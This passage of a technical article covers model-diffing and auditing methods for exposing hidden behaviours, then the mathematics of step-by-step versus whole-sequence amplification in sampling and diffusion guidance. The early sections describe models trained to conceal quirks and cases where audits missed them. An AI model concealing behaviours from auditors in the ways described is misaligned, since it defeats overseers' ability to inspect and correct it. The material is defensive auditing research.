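Amplification also fails when the relevant tokens are too unlikely to begin with. Suppose fine-tuning makes a revealing token ten times as likely, but it still reaches a probability of only one in ten million. At β = 5, its weight before rescaling is 0.01. An unrelated token whose probability rose fivefold to 0.001 by accident has a weight of about 3. After rescaling, the unrelated token has a probability of 76% and the revealing one 0.2%, so the text is probably nonsense.

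*Diff Mining* avoids this by reading the differences instead of generating text from them. The method runs both models on about 1,000 web pages, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions, and counts which tokens appear most often. The paper tests it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that has 52 habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and was trained to conceal them. The most frequent tokens included words related to at least a third of the habits, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". On Spanish and multilingual text, they also included colour words, which matched a habit that appears only in Spanish answers.

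A word list gives an auditor only a starting point. If "chocolate" were on the list, the auditor would have a subject to investigate but wouldn't know that the model puts chocolate in unsuitable recipes.

Amplifying what fine-tuning changed can miss habits that the baseline already had. An auditor can choose an earlier baseline, but this doesn't help if the habit came from pretraining. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a model to show a suspected behaviour while updating only 3–25% of its parameters. The behaviour then becomes more prominent in models that already had it than in models that didn't. Training too many parameters removes this difference, probably because any model can then learn the behaviour from scratch. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, but the auditor has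 to know which behaviour to test for.

### Comparing answers instead of logits

These logit methods need full access to both models' predictions, which companies rarely give outsiders. A less demanding option is to give two models the same prompts and have a third describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Its program groups similar differences, summarises each group in a sentence and checks the sentence on 500 new prompts.

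It correctly found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though this showed up in only 3.4% of the comparisons. It also found that the average length of the model's answers had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. It found an undocumented change in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%.

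However, it missed the hidden behaviour of a model trained to assume the user is a woman, because that assumption never appeared in the answers. Rare behaviours are hard to find for the same reason. A habit that occurs once in 10,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, and even if it did, a single example wouldn't form a group.

An auditing program can improve its chances of finding rare behaviour by choosing prompts as it goes. When Anthropic compared 13 sets of tools on AuditBench, the most effective ones used another model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly with models that were easier to audit. Some tools produced accurate evidence that the auditing program then ignored or misread, so a method that works well for a researcher may add little to an automated audit.

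*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes programs that question two models to find differences between them. When the change was subtle, these programs did better than programs that question only one model. But on a model with a secret behaviour, they found other differences and missed the intended one. The post attributes this miss to how the test model was made.

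## Why amplifying each step does not amplify the whole output in the same way

The (1+β) formula changes one prediction at a time, but people usually care about the finished text or picture. Amplifying every step by β does not amplify the whole output by β, in either language models or diffusion models. With a positive β, the step-by-step method gives too little weight to outputs that pass through points where the expert and the baseline disagree. Correct methods exist, but they are slow and don't always give better results.

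### Amplifying a text once or token by token

Let P(y) be the expert's probability for a whole text y, and Q(y) the baseline's. The tilted distribution applies the formula once, to whole texts:

tilted probability of y = P(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)]^β ÷ Z

Z is the total over all possible texts. Step-by-step sampling instead applies the formula to each token and rescales every time, so a text of n tokens has this probability:

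step-by-step probability of y = P(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)]^β ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Z₁ is the total over the vocabulary at the first token, Z₂ is the total at the second, and so on. Z₁ is the same for every text, but each later total depends on the tokens already chosen, so the two distributions differ by more than a constant factor.

Suppose a text has only two tokens, first A or B and then x or y. Both models choose A or B with probability 0.5. After A, both give x and y 0.5 each. After B, the expert gives x 0.9 and y 0.1, while the baseline gives them 0.5 each. At β = 1 the results are:

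| Text | Expert | Baseline | Weight before rescaling | Tilted | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Ay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Bx | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| By | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both models give the first token the same probabilities, so step-by-step amplification leaves A at 0.50. The tilted distribution gives A only about 0.38, because B can lead to Bx, the one text that is much more likely under the expert. After A, the weights of the next tokens add up to 1. After B, the weights of x and y are 1.62 and 0.02, which add up to 1.64. Step-by-step sampling divides the weights by their total at each step, which cancels B's advantage.

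The gap can grow quickly as the output gets longer. If B led to ten such choices in a row instead of one, its advantage would be 1.64 to the power 10, or about 141. B would then have a probability of 99.3% under the tilted distribution, but step-by-step sampling would still produce it only half the time.

For any positive β, the total at a step is 1 if the two models agree and more than 1 if they don't. Compared with amplifying the whole output, step-by-step sampling therefore always shifts probability away from texts on which the models disagree. At β = 0 and β = −1, every total is 1 and the two methods give the same result.

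In an audit where Bx was a harmful answer, step-by-step amplification would raise its frequency from 45% to 49%, whereas the tilted distribution would raise it to 61%. Logit diff amplification can only boost a behaviour from the token where the two models begin to differ, so it does little to boost one that starts with ordinary words. Reichherzer and colleagues' method for estimating failure rates avoids the error because it calculates how the step-by-step probabilities change with β.

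The derivation of language-model guidance by Sanchez and colleagues leaves out these totals. It starts from the tilted distribution, writes it as a product over tokens, and ends with the step-by-step rule. It joins these lines with "proportional to" signs, which are valid only if the omitted factor is the same for every text. The omitted factors here, Z₂, Z₃ and so on, vary between texts. In the example, Z₂ is 1 after A and 1.64 after B. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), a paper on generating pictures token by token, uses the same step rule but notes that the tilted interpretation of guidance is generally incorrect.

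Researchers who work on sequence labeling tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, have long known a related problem called label bias. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) explains that a model that normalizes its scores at every step, and has seen only part of its input, is less able to revise an early decision based on what comes later.

The tilted distribution can fail to exist when there is no limit on text length. Suppose that at every token the expert continues the text with probability 0.9 and the baseline with probability 0.5. At β = 1, each extra token multiplies the weight by 0.81 ÷ 0.5, or 1.62. The total weight over all lengths is infinite, so the tilted distribution exists only with a length limit, and most texts are close to that limit. Step-by-step sampling, by contrast, stops with a probability of 1.2% at each token, so its texts average about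 82 tokens.

### Taking the rest of the text into account

To sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time, a program would have to multiply each candidate's weight by the total weight of everything that could follow it. In the example, this gives A a weight of 0.5 × 1 and B a weight of 0.5 × 1.64, and rescaling gives A the correct probability of 0.38. A real model has far too many continuations to add up, so programs approximate.

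One approach, sequential Monte Carlo, writes many copies of the text in parallel:

1. The program extends every copy by one token, drawn from the ordinary step-by-step combination.
2. It multiplies each copy's weight by the total (Z₂, Z₃ and so on) that the step-by-step rule divided by.
3. When the weights become very uneven, it duplicates some of the heavy copies, drops some of the light ones and makes the weights equal again.
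4. At the end, it picks one finished copy at random, in proportion to weight.

With 1,000 copies in the example, about 500 begin with A and have a combined weight of 500. The other 500 or so begin with B and have a combined weight of 820, so the program picks A 38% of the time.

The correction happens only when the models disagree, which may be too late. With ten copies, an opening that has a probability of 1% is missing from all of them 90% of the time, and later reweighting cannot add it. Estimating what is likely to follow each opening would help. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) does this for text that must follow a fixed format, where blocking forbidden tokens one at a time causes the same kind of bias. It uses a simpler model to estimate which openings can lead to likely, valid endings, so it needs far fewer copies.

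In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) instead rewrite a single text repeatedly. They use only one model and sample each whole text with probability proportional to a power of the probability the model gives it. For texts of a fixed length, this is the tilted distribution with a uniform baseline. Its step-by-step counterpart is sampling at a low temperature.

Amplifying the probabilities of whole texts can favor a different opening than amplifying each token's probability. Suppose one opening leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and another leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives the openings total weights of 0.16 and 0.12. Squaring at the first token gives them weights of 0.16 and 0.36. Karan and Du argue that amplifying whole texts suits reasoning, where an opening with many mediocre continuations can be a bad choice.

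Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two versions' weights, and otherwise returns to the old one. The program never has to calculate Z, because Z cancels out of this ratio. After ten attempted rewrites, it moves on to the next block. The same procedure could work with two models, since both can score a finished text.

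### Whether whole-text sampling helps

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* gives the clearest evidence that multiplying probabilities token by token can produce different texts from multiplying the probabilities of whole texts. It multiplies GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist is" by those after "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. Multiplying token by token gives too much weight to endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because a word like "a" suits both prompts at the start. To check this, the paper scored 200 endings with a prompt asking for a favourite "physicist and author". The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for whole-text products and 0.090 for token-by-token products.

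The gains on practical tasks are smaller. Combining two prompts for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, gave 26.2% accuracy (margin of error 1.6 points) at sorting words with step-by-step multiplication and 28.5% (1.1 points) with ten resampled copies. For Llama 3.1 8B writing structured data, each answer took 0.33 seconds with the model alone, 1.9 with step-by-step multiplication, 4.6 with ten copies and 19.5 with 75.

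Karan and Du found larger gains on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of them with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with whole-text sampling. Low-temperature sampling, which works step by step and takes less compute, therefore achieved about three-quarters of the improvement. Reinforcement learning reached 78.5%. On two other models, whole-text sampling beat low temperature by 7.8 and 3.0 points.

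It also generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens. That multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so a 6,000-token answer would need about 78 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling with the same settings.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on newer models and harder problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

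| Test | Model | Greedy | Sampling at temperature 0.6 | Whole-text sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

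Whole-text sampling helps a little on MATH-500 but not reliably on the harder AIME. It made Qwen3-4B-Base more consistent on MATH-500 but did not increase the number of problems it could solve. Given eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 under standard sampling.

On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The sampler may not have had enough rewrites to reach its target on such long texts. But the target itself could also be the cause, since repetitive text has a high probability under most language models. Subtracting a weaker model's predictions might reduce that problem, but these experiments either used only one model or multiplied predictions together, so they are indirect evidence about the (1+β) formula.

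Several newer methods reduce the computation needed for whole-text sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting around tokens where the model is uncertain, with reported speed-ups of up to 12.6 times over the standard procedure and similar accuracy. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses resampled copies. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids repeated rewriting by correcting each token's low-temperature probability for its likely continuations.

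### Adding noise before or after tilting

Diffusion models have a similar problem. Guidance tilts the noisy versions of the two distributions, with and without the label, at each noise level. Sampling from the tilted distribution would require tilting the clean distributions first and then adding noise to the result.

The order of tilting and adding noise matters even for bell curves. Suppose a pixel's value has a mean of zero with or without the label, but a variance of 1 with it and 2 without it. At β = 1, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.67, and adding noise with a variance of 1 raises this to 1.67. If the noise is added first, the variances become 2 and 3, and tilting then gives a variance of 1.5. The guided score is the correct score for the distribution with variance 1.5, not the one with variance 1.67.

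Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, worked out exactly what guidance produces in this example. Some samplers add a little noise at each step and others are deterministic. Both kinds give the same distribution without guidance but different distributions with it. The table shows the variance of the results.

| β | Tilted distribution | Sampler with fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
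|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Both samplers produce less varied output than the tilted distribution would. At β = 4, the deterministic sampler's output has less than a fifth of the intended variance.

Bradley and Nakkiran also offer a more accurate description of guidance. In the limit of many small steps, each guided step of the sampler that adds fresh noise is equivalent to a prediction followed by a correction. The prediction removes some noise using the label but no guidance. The correction moves the picture slightly towards the tilted version of the current noisy distributions and adds a little randomness. The correction's strength is 2β rather than β. If the program repeated the correction many times at each noise level, the picture would become a sample from that level's tilted distribution, but ordinary guidance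 makes only one correction before moving to the next level.

### Samples at the edge

The difference can also be qualitative. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) consider two classes of picture that don't overlap. Every picture in the chosen class then has a 100% probability of belonging to it, so tilting multiplies each one's chance of being drawn by the same factor and changes nothing, however large β is.

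Guided sampling still changes the results. Noise blurs the two classes into each other, so a noisy picture belongs more clearly to its own class the further it is from the other class. Guidance therefore pushes it away from the other class. Chidambaram and colleagues prove for a one-dimensional case that strong guidance moves nearly all the samples close to the far edge of their class, even if the network's predictions are perfect. Similarly, users find that pictures become exaggerated and alike at high guidance strengths.

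With imperfect predictions, samples can leave the class. Under strong guidance, a sample's path swings out beyond the edge of the class and then returns. The network has seen little data there, and a small error in its predictions can prevent the return. For any level of error, there are cases where a large enough β produces samples unlike anything in the data. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the largest guidance strength at which paths don't swing out and come back.

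In a one-dimensional example from Pfrommer and colleagues, the distribution with the label has clusters at −3 and 3, and the distribution without it is a single bell curve centred at 0. At β = 2, the tilted distribution has two symmetric clusters at −9 and 9. Guided sampling also moves the clusters apart, but it makes them lopsided, with fewer samples in the outer tails and more on the side nearer zero. The tilted distribution accounts for the exaggerated features in this example, but not for the pull towards the picture generated from zero noise.

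### The exact distribution and a guidance schedule

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive a formula for the output of deterministic guidance in general. Apart from rescaling, it is:

guided density = tilted density × exp(−½ × β(1 + β) × D)

D adds up the squared difference between the scores with and without the label along the path from noise to the finished picture, weighted by how fast the noise level is changing. For positive β, a picture loses probability if the two scores differed along its path. Dividing by Z₂, Z₃ and so on has the same effect on text.

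The formula requires the whole path, so it doesn't provide a quick way to sample from the tilted distribution. Jiang and Ma use it to decide how strong guidance should be at each step. In a standard noise schedule, the rate of noising varies by a factor of about 100, so a constant β gives far more influence to the noisiest steps. Their schedule compensates for this:

β at a step = constant × overall strength × a × σ² ÷ rate of noising

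Here a is the share of the clean picture and σ the share of noise, as in diffusion training. The factor a weakens guidance when the picture is almost all noise, and σ² weakens it near the end of generation, where errors in the scores have more effect. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, the schedule reduced oversaturation at high guidance strengths and improved the balance between variety and quality. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found a similar pattern by experiment, restricting guidance to the middle noise levels.

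Other researchers try to sample from the tilted distribution itself. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) generates many samples in parallel, then reweights and resamples them as in the method for text. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) needs only one sample at a time. It generates a picture with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds some noise and removes it with guidance.

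### Masked diffusion models

Some diffusion models generate text by starting with every token hidden, or masked, and revealing the tokens in a random order. Rescaling the amplified probabilities of whole sequences so that they sum to 1 would require adding up N^L terms, where N is the vocabulary size and L is the number of tokens in the sequence. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore rescales the probabilities for each token separately, which requires only N terms per token.

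He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, solve the cases of one and two tokens, assuming a perfect network. With one token, guidance produces exactly the tilted distribution. Tokens that also occur in other classes become rarer as β rises, and eventually disappear if the class has any tokens that occur in no other class. With two tokens, guidance no longer produces the tilted distribution.

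Applied to the example with A and B, their equations give A a probability of about 0.42 under guidance, between the 0.38 of the tilted distribution and the 0.50 of left-to-right sampling. The model sometimes reveals the second token first. If that token is x, the expert favours B more than the baseline does, so guidance can amplify the preference. The order in which a model fills in a text therefore affects how close guidance comes to the tilted distribution.

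Resampling also works for these models. In *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors*, Hasan, Ohanesian and colleagues (2026) use it to sample from sharpened distributions and products of distributions without further training, and they report better results in code generation.

### Good samples without the tilted distribution

People use guidance to get good pictures or text, and the tilted distribution may not be the best way to do that. For two classes that don't overlap, it offers no improvement over the model without guidance, and in the example of text with no length limit, it doesn't exist. Most of the benefits measured for contrastive decoding and image guidance came from the step-by-step method, so they don't depend on what the tilted distribution would have produced. The difference between the two matters more where the theory is about whole outputs, as with the rescaling of a training penalty.

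Li and Jiao (2025), in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution*, prove a benefit of guidance. They score each finished picture by the reciprocal of the probability that it belongs to the requested class. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of about 1.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives 100, so the average depends mostly on the worst failures. Without guidance, the expected score stays the same as the sampler removes noise. Guidance moves each noisy picture in the direction that lowers its expected score, so the average falls. The proof covers general data, not just bell curves, and doesn't use the tilted distribution.

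The guarantee applies to the average, not to every picture. Li and Jiao generated 20 pictures for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes at various strengths and scored them with an image classifier. The average improved as β rose, but at every strength below 10 some pictures were less recognisable than they would have been without guidance. The proof also does not cover variety or natural colours, so the faults that appear at high strengths do not contradict it.
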